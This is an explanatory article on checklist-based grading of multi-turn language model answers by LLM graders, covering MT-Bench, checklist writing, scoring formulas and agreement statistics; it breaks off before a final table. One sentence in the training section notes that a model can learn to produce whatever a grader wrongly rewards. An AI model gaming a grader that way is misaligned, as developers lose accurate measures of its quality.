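# Checklist-based grading by language models: how well it tracks human judgements of multi-turn answers

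## What is checklist-based grading, and why is a language model doing it?

Checklist-based grading is a method for assessing the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model writes an answer, and a second model, the grader, marks each item on a list of specific criteria as met or unmet. People used to do this grading. Developers use the method to compare models, report on new ones and train them, mostly on tasks where many different answers are acceptable.

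A short conversation shows the mechanics. A user asks a chatbot for a travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, with cultural experiences and the sights no visitor should miss. The chatbot writes one. The user's second message reads: "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." Both requests come from MT-Bench, a set of test questions from 2023. Suppose the chatbot now returns six sentences about the same trip. Five begin with words like "Aloha" and "At", and the last begins with "Mahalo". A checklist for this reply could have four items:

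- Does every sentence start with the letter A?
- Does the text describe the same trip as the first version?
- Does it still cover cultural experiences?
- Does it still recommend particular attractions?

The grader answers no, yes, yes, yes. The simplest scoring rule is to take the share of yeses, which gives the reply 0.75. Anyone who finds that score too harsh or too lenient can see which item lowered it and dispute that item.

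A grader that received only the last reply could check the letter A and little else, because the trip, the culture and the sights come from earlier in the conversation. A reply that depends on earlier messages is called a multi-turn answer.

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) defines a checklist as a set of yes/no questions for assessing a text. Each question is an item. The Hawaii list is instance-specific, meaning it fits only one conversation, while some checklists serve a whole task, such as every summary in a dataset. "Rubric" is an older, broader term borrowed from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a score for each dimension, such as fluency, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a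 yes/no question. Checklists are atomic rubrics, but many papers just call them rubrics, often with points attached to the items. These papers also tend to call the grader an "LLM judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

### Questions without an answer key

A program can't mark the Hawaii post against an answer key, as it could a multiple-choice test, because two excellent posts may share hardly any phrases. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. They do poorly even on summaries, where the source article limits what a good answer can contain. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.17 between one version of ROUGE and human ratings of summaries, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

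That leaves people, who are slow and cost money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their raters $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour, which works out at under two minutes per question. They had six models, which make 15 pairs, and 80 questions. Judging every pair once on every question therefore takes 1,200 judgements and, at a dollar each, costs $1,200. A seventh model would add $480. These raters were mostly graduate students. A medical or legal test needs more expensive raters, and a developer who changes a model every week needs new judgements each time.

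Lee and colleagues had three OpenAI models grade 1,600 summaries. GPT-4 Turbo did the job for about $66, GPT-4o for a third of that, and GPT-4o-mini for only $1.30. That is about four cents a summary for GPT-4 Turbo and less than a tenth of a cent for GPT-4o-mini. These low prices explain the appeal of grading with a language model, whether or not the grades are good.

### Three ways to grade

In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In holistic scoring, it gives one answer a single mark, typically from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues' prompts for these two methods list the same considerations: "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Neither prompt specifies how to weigh depth against accuracy, or what separates a 6 from a 7. The third method, checklist-based grading, puts those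 decisions in the list instead of leaving them to the grader.

Pairwise comparison works well when two answers are close in quality, because ranking two texts is often easier than scoring one. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it kept its verdict only 65% of the time, though this was a hard test and people would also struggle to separate some of those answers. A win also doesn't show whether either answer was good.

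Holistic scoring doesn't require comparing answers in pairs, and it needs only one pass per answer. But the scores can miss small differences, and they shift when the grader changes. A score also doesn't show the reason behind it. One grader might reasonably give the Hawaii reply an 8 because it is a lively post with a single slip, and another might reasonably give it a 3 because it ignores an explicit instruction.

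With a checklist, the grader still works in a single pass, and there is no second answer whose position could sway the result. But a person or a model must first write a suitable list. A developer can also give the grader a reference solution to compare with, which helps in mathematics and works with any of the three methods.

### What MT-Bench showed

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of language models as graders, though people had tried the idea before in blog posts and scattered papers. For their benchmark, MT-Bench, they wrote 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, and gave each a follow-up like the one about the letter A. Six models answered, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training. Then 58 people cast around 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the pairs too.

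On the first turn, GPT-4 and a human rater chose the same winner 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two human raters. On the second turn, the figures were 85% and 82%. Nearly every later paper on the subject repeats the claim that came from these results, that a strong model agrees with people in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agree with each other.

The comparison with people holds up fairly well, but the 80% figure needs more care because it excludes ties. Zheng and colleagues also counted a comparison as a tie when swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-4's verdict, so the figure leaves out those cases too. Excluding ties leaves 859 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a human vote. When ties are included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. Random votes would agree 33% of the time.

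Agreement also depended on which models were compared. It ranged from 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer comparing this month's version of a model with last month's has a harder case, where agreement is near 70%.

The human votes also recorded preference rather than correctness. The raters worked from almost the same loose instructions as GPT-4, so a shared preference for detailed answers would count as agreement. In a small test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials under the standard prompt. The study also didn't test long conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes MT-Bench as static evaluation because the user's second message is the same whatever the model answered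 to the first. Even with two turns, GPT-4 sometimes mixed up which model had given which earlier answer unless it received both conversations in full.

MT-Bench had no checklists. Its result is about pairwise verdicts and holistic scores, so it isn't evidence that a model grades reliably with a checklist. Zheng and colleagues listed combining accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure as a limitation, and suggested that later work should separate them.

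### From scores to checklists

Later work found more wrong with the single number than its breadth. A ten-point scale offers ten grades, but a grader may not be able to use them. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026)

 recounts what happened with ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4 gave marks from 1 to 10. Set against human scores, the marks fell into only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. A 6 and a 10 meant about the same thing.

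Lee and colleagues similarly complain that graders have trouble telling good texts from better ones, and add that different graders give the same text different marks. They blame vague criteria combined with a 1-to-5 scale. "Fluency", for example, covers spelling, grammar, completeness and readability, and each grader weights these differently. They propose replacing broad questions that call for an opinion, such as "How well does the sentence adhere to or deviate from standard grammar rules?", with narrower ones that mostly have a definite answer, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" Across 12 graders, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, this change raised average agreement between graders by 0.45.

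*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this instability and two related problems. A grader reinterprets the criteria every time it applies them, so changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the criteria can change the mark. Its scores often come without evidence that a reader could check against the text. It may also be consistently stricter or more lenient than human raters. A fixed checklist helps most with the reinterpretation. It does little about strictness, because the percentage of "yes" answers doesn't match a teacher's marks out of 5 any better than the model's own score did. Hong and colleagues add a separate calibration step to correct this.

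Sharing a checklist can make graders much more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, reports that the correlation between graders rose from 0.35 to 0.82 once they all used the same frozen checklist. That figure measures agreement among the graders, and they had not yet been compared with human experts. Even agreed scores can miss bad writing. A Hawaii post that opened every sentence with "Also" would pass all four items above, so every competent grader would give it full marks, even though most readers would soon stop reading.

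*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a five-point scale modestly improved the reliability of grades for qualities such as coherence, while a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain. More detailed instructions made grades more consistent when the prompt changed but barely improved the graders' ability to tell texts apart. Some of a checklist's benefit may therefore come from spelling out the criteria, regardless of the yes/no format.

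### What rests on the grades

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is probably the best-known benchmark of this kind. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), the model being tested must answer the user's last message in each of 5,000 stored conversations, and physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. GPT-4.1 decided whether the answer met each criterion.

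Such scores now accompany the release of new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in September, gives it 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' work, and gives the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5. Both scores are corrected for length. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy checklist items, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without the deduction, GPT-6 Astra would score 68.2. That 3.5-point difference is nearly as large as the 4.2-point gap between the two models, which gives some idea of how much a scoring decision can affect results.

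Checklists are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards what scores well. Programs can score mathematics and code, but not a blog post or a piece of advice, and *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) lists several methods that use checklists or rubrics to score such answers. For training, *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, with an average of about seven yes/no criteria each, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. Grading cost about $12 in total. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Scores from a second grader, GPT-5.4-mini, on fresh answers also suggested an improvement, but were inconclusive. A grader's mistakes do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

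### Old graders and new ones

Much of the early evidence for checklist-based grading comes from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and even GPT-4o is now an old grader. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator 85.8% of the time on whether a written rationale supported its verdict, compared with 91.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the main grader and the annotator could see its verdicts, so the true gap may be smaller.

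Studies from 2026 mostly use newer models. Zhou and Tan grade with GPT-5. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and finds correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between their scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) tests Gemma-4-31B, a model that anyone can download, against physicians' verdicts on HealthBench criteria. The model matches those verdicts slightly better than other physicians do (0.698 against 0.672 on macro F1, a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight). *MeditronFO* also finds that changing the grader shifts HealthBench scores by different amounts for different kinds of criteria, so it compares models only under a single grader.

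The old graders are still in use. Hong and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models. The UK AI Security Institute's ready-made version of *HealthBench* uses GPT-4o-mini as its default grader.

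## How is a checklist written and turned into a score?

Four items were enough for the Hawaii post. A benchmark needs thousands, and whoever writes them decides much of what its scores will mean.

### Who writes the items

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model follows instructions, using checklists written by experts. The experts broke 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. The experts turned it into eight questions, including whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether every review is a single sentence. A second expert checked each set of questions, and the set went into the benchmark only when both experts found the questions clear and impossible to divide further.

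*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach for law and finance. 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 checklist items each, 19,356 items in all. An independent expert reviewed the finished lists and agreed with 93.9% of the items.

About 30% of the PRBench tasks are conversations of several turns, up to ten, in which the expert wrote the user's messages and an openly available model supplied the replies. As in HealthBench, each tested model writes only the final answer, so an item can mention a particular figure from an earlier reply. In MT-Bench, each model continues from its own first answer, so an item written in advance can only refer to it in general terms, such as "the first version" in the Hawaii list.

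Experts are expensive, so many developers have a model write the checklist items. For *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual test of instruction-following, GPT-4o was told to split each instruction into yes/no requirements without inferring anything beyond the text. This works for requirements the user states, but it leaves out unstated ones, such as the rest breaks and accessible routes that a walking tour for the elderly needs.

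The walking tour is an example from *RubricBench* by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference and had models pick the better answer in each pair, once with a checklist the model had written itself and once with a human-written one. The models included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the human checklists. Two annotators had independently drafted each human checklist without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer had merged the drafts.

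The gap on everyday material is probably smaller, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose hard pairs. In many of them the worse answer was longer or better formatted, which tends to mislead models. Chen and colleagues note that model-written lists favour format and length and neglect whether a plan is feasible or safe, and that extra computing time doesn't fix this. They also report that different models write quite different lists for the same task. If a model drafts the items and a person edits them, the person probably helps most by adding unstated requirements.

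### What makes an item gradable

*Rubricon* (2026), *GIM* (2026) and Akyürek and colleagues all set out rules for writing items, and the rules are nearly the same.

An item should test one requirement. Suppose an item reads "Lists three warning signs and gives a phone number", and the answer has the signs but no number. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, instruct their grader to mark such an item as unmet. This is consistent, but the answer gets no credit for the signs. Models also write items that combine requirements. Some of the constraints that GPT-4o invented for *XIFBench* did this, which is one reason the benchmark has a separate splitting step.

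The condition for a yes should be clear, as it is when the question is whether a response contains ten reviews. Another question, from InFoBench, is whether a questionnaire is helpful to hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues concede that people have trouble agreeing on what "helpful" means.

An item should also contain whatever the grader needs to judge it. A grader can check "States that the filing deadline is 15 April" against the answer alone, but must already know the deadline to check "States the correct filing deadline". But such detail can make an item too strict. If an item mentions side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", an answer that names only cramps should probably pass, and Zhang, Li and colleagues tell their grader to accept it.

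Finally, items shouldn't overlap, or an answer can lose several points for one mistake. The hotel-review list breaks this rule. Three of its eight questions are about the summary: whether there is one, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the main points. An answer with ten perfect reviews and no summary fails all three and scores 5/8.

Some items describe faults, so a yes lowers the score. For example, one PRBench item reads "The response discusses IRC Section 355", a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. The grader has to report whether the fault is present and leave the penalty to the formula, which is easy to get wrong when the item reads "fails to give the user accurate information". Zhang, Li and colleagues use a good part of their prompt to explain this, with worked examples.

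### Five ways to generate a checklist

Zhou and Tan built AutoChecklist as a software library that puts published methods for generating checklists behind one interface. They sort these methods into five families. Two of them produce instance-specific checklists:

- **Direct:** a model reads the prompt, sometimes with a reference answer, and writes the questions in one step. A method called TICK works like this.
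- **Contrastive:** a model first collects good and bad answers to the prompt, then writes questions that tell them apart.

The other three produce one checklist for a whole dataset:

- **Inductive:** a model turns a pile of comments, such as user feedback, into general questions.
- **Deductive:** experts name the qualities that matter, such as fluency, and a model breaks each into questions. CheckEval is the example here.
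- **Interactive:** people and models think aloud while they evaluate texts, and a model sorts the remarks into questions.

An instance-specific list can include the rule about the letter A, which no list for all blog posts would contain. But scores for different prompts are then based on different criteria. A shared list makes scores easier to compare, and people can check it carefully because there is only one. Hong and colleagues have a model convert a human rubric into a checklist once, then use that exact version for every text in the task. *HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a test of long texts, falls between these two approaches, with four to six questions for each type of task, such as screenplays or news summaries.

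A first draft of a checklist usually needs revision. AutoChecklist has optional steps that merge duplicate questions, filter out unsuitable ones and check that a model can apply the rest. The software in *Rubricon* drafts five lists and keeps the one whose items best separate strong models' answers from weak ones'. It then adds missing criteria and removes any that an evasive answer could satisfy. Choosing a list by how well it separates answers gives no credit for essential requirements that every model meets.

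Zhou and Tan's validation used only 100 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public collection in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. GPT-5-mini wrote a checklist for each prompt, and GPT-5 graded both answers. With direct checklists, the better answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. With contrastive checklists, it scored higher in 70, lower in 16 and the same in 14. The difference of five pairs could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that the direct method is better.

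They also graded 100 summaries with shared checklists. Correlations with expert ratings ranged from 0.54 (relevance, with the deductive checklist) to 0.84 (factual consistency, with the interactive one). The methods were not designed for grading authors' replies to peer reviews, and scores for those replies correlated only weakly with the reviewers' ratings of the papers (0.19 to 0.27). This is to be expected, because a rating depends mostly on the paper, not the reply.

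### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help plan a dinner for six. The user has already mentioned a guest's nut allergy and turned down a mushroom soup. The chatbot then writes a menu that includes the soup and gives quantities for four.

| Item | Points | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No dish contains nuts | 5 | Yes |
| The menu has three courses | 3 | Yes |
| The quantities are for six people | 3 | No |
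| One course can be made the day before | 2 | Yes |
| There is a shopping list | 2 | Yes |
| Fault: includes a dish the user turned down | −4 | Yes |

**Share of items met.** This is the rule that gave the Hawaii reply 0.75:

score = items met ÷ all items

If the fault counts as a failed item, the menu passes four of six items and scores 67%. The points don't affect this score. A menu that got the quantities right but was full of nuts would also score 67%.

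**Weighted points.** With *w* for an item's points, and *z* equal to 1 if the grader answers yes and 0 if not, Zhang, Li and colleagues compute:

score = Σ *wz* ÷ Σ max(*w*, 0)

The menu earns 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12 points and loses 4 for the soup, which leaves 8. The positive items are worth 15 points in total, so the menu scores 8/15, or 53%. The menu with nuts and correct quantities would score 6/15, or 40%.

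*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains that the denominator excludes the penalty because a perfect answer earns every positive point and commits no fault. Full marks are therefore 15. A reply that met no requirement and included the soup would score −4/15, or −27%. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) keeps such negative scores. Akyürek and colleagues clip their overall scores to between 0 and 1, but when they compare models on one category of items, they rescale the scores so that the worst possible is 0 and the best possible is 1. On that scale the menu gets (8 + 4) ÷ (15 + 4), or 63%. They rescale because a category may consist entirely of faults, in which case the usual formula would divide by zero.

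If **all items are required**, the menu fails. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark, and setting that mark at the maximum makes every item compulsory. This rule suits the item about nuts much better than the one about the shopping list. Long lists also become harder to pass, since an answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent items has only a 35% chance of meeting them all. The grader's errors add up in the same way, and a single wrong "no" fails a perfect answer. MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, avoids the problem by using one yes/no question per conversation.

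**A holistic score informed by the checklist.** The grader can also read the checklist and then give one mark for the whole answer, as in the individual scores of WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues use a mark from 0 to 100 when a grader has to choose the best of several answers. The grader can consider things the list omits, such as whether the dishes on the menu go together, but nobody can recompute the mark from the checklist items.

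There is a further choice in combining prompts. InFoBench's measure, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, divides all the questions answered yes across the dataset by the number of questions:

DRFR = questions answered yes ÷ all questions in the dataset

A prompt with eight questions therefore counts four times as much as one with two. InFoBench's easy and hard sets have almost the same number of prompts, but the hard set contains 1,560 of the 2,250 questions. With GPT-4 as grader, Claude 2.1 scored 82.9% on the easy set and 87.9% on the hard one. Its overall score of 86.4% put it third of six models. If the two sets had counted equally, it would have come fifth, behind Gemini Pro and Llama 2. These models are long out of date, but the same weighting can affect how newer models rank.

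Qin and colleagues also tested whether the questions help people agree. Three experts rated five models' answers to 50 instructions, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. The researchers converted both sets of ratings into verdicts on which model did better. Agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.28 with the scale and 0.53 with the questions. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the experts had already read every answer once. GPT-4's answers to the questions matched the experts' majority 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowdworkers. Using GPT-4 cost $19.40, compared with $1,416 for the experts.

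A grader can score checklist items on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Hong and colleagues require the grader to score each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and to cite evidence from the text. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared yes/no verdicts with marks from 0 to 10 per item. With the larger of their two graders, GPT-OSS-20B, the marks were less accurate than yes/no verdicts in all four settings, but models trained on the marks usually did better. This may be because finer marks separate answers that would otherwise tie, and tied answers give a model nothing to learn from.

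### Where the points come from

How many points each checklist item gets is also a judgement. Akyürek and colleagues' experts first chose one of six levels for each item, from "Critically Important" to "Critically Detrimental", and then chose a number within that level. The full scale ran from −10 to 10. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, uses nearly the same levels on a scale from −3 to 3.

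Such scales can still give the essentials too little weight. *Autorubric* describes a set of 65 research questions with 931 checklist items. Core findings are worth 3 points each but make up only 14% of the items. Another 51% are worth 2 points each, and the remaining 35% are nice-to-have details worth 1. On a checklist with those proportions, an answer could miss every core finding and still score about 77%.

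The points experts assign to checklist items don't track importance very well either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared these points with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each item was. The average correlation was about 0.2. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 checklists that allowed a comparison, meaning that less necessary items tended to earn more points.

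Que and colleagues derive the points from data. Five annotators answered each checklist for a sample of texts and gave every text an overall score. A linear regression then found the weights that best reproduced those scores. This is better than guessing the weights, but the annotators based their overall scores on their own checklist answers, so the regression may have recovered little more than how they tend to add up those answers. A linear regression also can't represent a veto, such as a rule that a menu containing nuts fails whatever else is right.

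In a long checklist, a topic can also gain weight just because it has many items. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets against 129 items, prevents this by fixing the weight of each category in advance. Adding a tenth item to a category then reduces the weight of the other nine but doesn't affect other categories.

### One item at a time, or all together

A grader can check one item per call or the whole list at once. Grading one model's answers to PRBench takes 19,356 calls with one item per call and 1,100 with the whole list. Que and colleagues had GPT-4o grade all items together to save money. Qin and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4 one after another in a single conversation that included its earlier verdicts.

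People who like one thing about a person or a text tend to rate everything else about it higher too, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this effect as a reason to judge each item in a separate call. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests graders on material with images, found that GPT-4o did worse on every measure when it judged all criteria in one pass, even when explicitly told to keep them apart, though other models reacted differently.

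Zhang, Li and colleagues found that grading all the checklist items together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. They measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models, not against human judgements. The smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient, especially on items in the early and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

The most detailed study is *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Rubric interference means that the verdict on one item changes depending on which other items are judged in the same call. In one case, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when it judged that item alone, and 2 when it judged the item together with two others.

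The study used four openly available graders and three datasets, including 500 HealthBench conversations with up to ten items each. The main test compared each item's verdict alone with its verdict in the full list. Further tests compared shorter with longer lists, shuffled the items, and added irrelevant items from other conversations. Graders gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they simply repeated a task, so random variation explains little of what follows. These are the HealthBench results, with GPT-4.1 as an outside reference:

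| Grader | Item verdicts unchanged | Answers with every verdict unchanged | Match with GPT-4.1, items alone | Match with GPT-4.1, items together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 8% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The 36% for the largest grader mostly reflects the number of items on each checklist. Qwen3-32B changed its verdict on roughly one item in nine, so with eight or ten items, few answers kept all their verdicts. The rate per item was almost the same with two items (10.5%) as with eight (11.6%). Longer lists did more harm on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions where each item gets 0 to 4 points, and the average shift grew from 0.20 points with two items to 0.36 with eight. Shuffling the items also changed about 10% of Qwen3-32B's HealthBench verdicts.

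When graders saw all the items together, the two smallest matched GPT-4.1 more often and the two larger ones slightly less often, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a worse one. Related items may sometimes give a weak grader useful context. The inconsistency is still a nuisance for a benchmark, because adding or moving an item can change the verdicts on the others.

The study's remedy is to train a grader to give the same verdicts on a full list as it gives item by item. This raised the share of HealthBench verdicts that matched from 87.4% to 90.3% for Qwen3-14B, but not for Qwen3-32B. The four graders are far weaker than the strongest models of 2026, which may well be more consistent. A developer can check by grading a few hundred answers both ways before choosing to grade the full list in a single call.

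## What counts as agreement with human raters?

To check a grader, researchers usually have people judge some of the same answers with the same checklist, then compare the two sets of verdicts. They often report the result as a single percentage, but a grader can reach 85% agreement either by judging accurately or by marking nearly every item "yes". Whether 85% is a good result also depends on how often people agree with each other.

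### One hundred verdicts

Suppose a person and a grader each judge the same 100 checklist items:

| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| **Grader: fail** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the grader and the human rater give the same verdict, which here is (75 + 10) ÷ 100, or 85%. But a grader can score well on this measure by always giving the more common verdict. One that passed every answer without reading it would agree with this rater on 80 of the 100 items.

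Cohen's kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement the grader and the person would reach if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. The grader passes 85% of items and the person 80%, so by chance they would both pass 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of items and both fail 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%. That makes *p*ₑ 0.71. Since *p*ₒ is 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

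Macro F1 measures how well the grader handles both kinds of verdict, including the rarer one. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of items on which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times either gave it. For passes this is 150 ÷ (85 + 80), or 0.91. For fails it is 20 ÷ (15 + 20), or 0.57. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.74, so the 20 fails count as much as the 80 passes.

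Kappa and macro F1 are both low because the grader passed half of the 20 items that the human rater failed. A developer using this grader to find faults would miss half of them.

Suppose the test is harder and the person passes only 47 items. The grader and the person both pass 42 items and both fail 43. They still disagree on 15, with 10 passed only by the grader and 5 only by the person. Raw agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement falls to about 50%, so kappa rises to 0.70.

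| Case | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly passes | 85% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Passes and fails evenly split | 85% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Mostly passes, and the grader passes everything | 80% | 0 | 0.44 |

The same problem arises when most answers fail, as may happen on a hard benchmark like MultiChallenge. A grader that marked every answer as a fail could then have high raw agreement with human raters.

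*Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the difference between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". It is 0.37 in the case with mostly passes and 0.15 in the evenly split one. A gap can therefore appear even without a lopsided split. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of what happens when one rating dominates. Those figures imply a chance agreement of 51%. If the ratings were yes/no, a nearly even split would produce that level of chance agreement, so 80% raw agreement can give a kappa of 0.59 without one rating dominating.

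Kappa can also understate agreement. If one rater passes all 50 items and another passes 49, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is 0. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because most cases in its validation sets have the same expected answer. It relies on raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which fall less when one verdict dominates. But PABAK and AC1 also overrate a grader that passes everything. The one in the table above gets 0.60 on PABAK and 0.76 on AC1.

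*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that anyone choosing a grader should measure its accuracy against known correct verdicts instead of agreement between raters. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of true passes that the grader passes and the share of true fails that it fails. If the person in the first table is always right, the grader's rates are 94% and 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 72%. The two rates don't depend on how common passes are, and researchers can later use them to correct a model's score for the grader's errors. However, this approach treats a person's verdicts as known truth, and they may be wrong. Publishing all four cells of the table would let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

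### Scores and rankings

When a checklist produces a score, researchers mostly compare it with human scores through a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If people give four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1, the highest possible, even though the grader scores every answer a point lower. Pearson correlation is therefore useful for checking whether the grader's differences between answers are in proportion to people's, but not for checking whether the grader is consistently too strict.

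Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks, so only the order matters. Suppose people give four models 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the grader gives them 50, 51, 52 and 95. Spearman correlation is 1, because the order is identical. Pearson correlation is 0.80, because the grader scores the first three models almost equally and the fourth far higher, while the human scores are evenly spaced.

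Kendall correlation is the number of pairs that two raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A common version, tau-b, also adjusts for ties. In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), three legal experts and a grader, Qwen3.6-27B, scored six models. Six models make 15 pairs, and on average the grader and an expert ordered 90% of them the same way. The other 10% were reversed, so Kendall correlation was 0.80. Spearman correlation, which gives more weight to large differences in rank, was 0.89.

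A grader can rank models accurately even when many of its verdicts on individual items are wrong. In the first table, the grader got 15 items wrong by the person's standards, but its pass rate was only five points too high, because the errors went in both directions and partly cancelled. This cancelling helps the ranking only if the errors affect all the models about equally.

### The human ceiling

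Human raters also disagree with one another about answers. Their level of agreement, called the human ceiling, is the usual standard for judging a grader. If two lawyers give different verdicts on 20% of items, no grader can match both on those items, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%.

This example also shows that "ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a grader could agree with the lawyers 90% of the time on average, although they agree with each other only 80% of the time. Suppose every item has a correct verdict, and each person gets 85% right, with independent mistakes. Two people will agree on about 75% of items, because both are right or both are wrong. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 85% of the time. A grader that agrees with each of them about 75% of the time is as accurate as they are.

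A grader's agreement with a majority vote can't be fairly compared with the agreement between two individual raters. If three people who are each right 85% of the time vote on each item, their majority is right about 94% of the time. A grader that is also right 85% of the time agrees with one person on 75% of items but with the majority on 81%. Comparing that 81% with the 75% agreement between two people makes the grader seem more accurate than the people, although it is equally accurate.

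*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured agreement depends on whether graders are compared with one person or with the average of several. Five graders (GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) and three people rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, on topics in health, finance and daily life. For "task quality", which covers constraints that a rater can verify, the correlation between two people was 0.47. The graders' correlation with the average of the three people was 0.52, apparently better than a human's, but their correlation with one person at a time was 0.42.

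These are the Pearson correlations when every comparison is between two individual raters:

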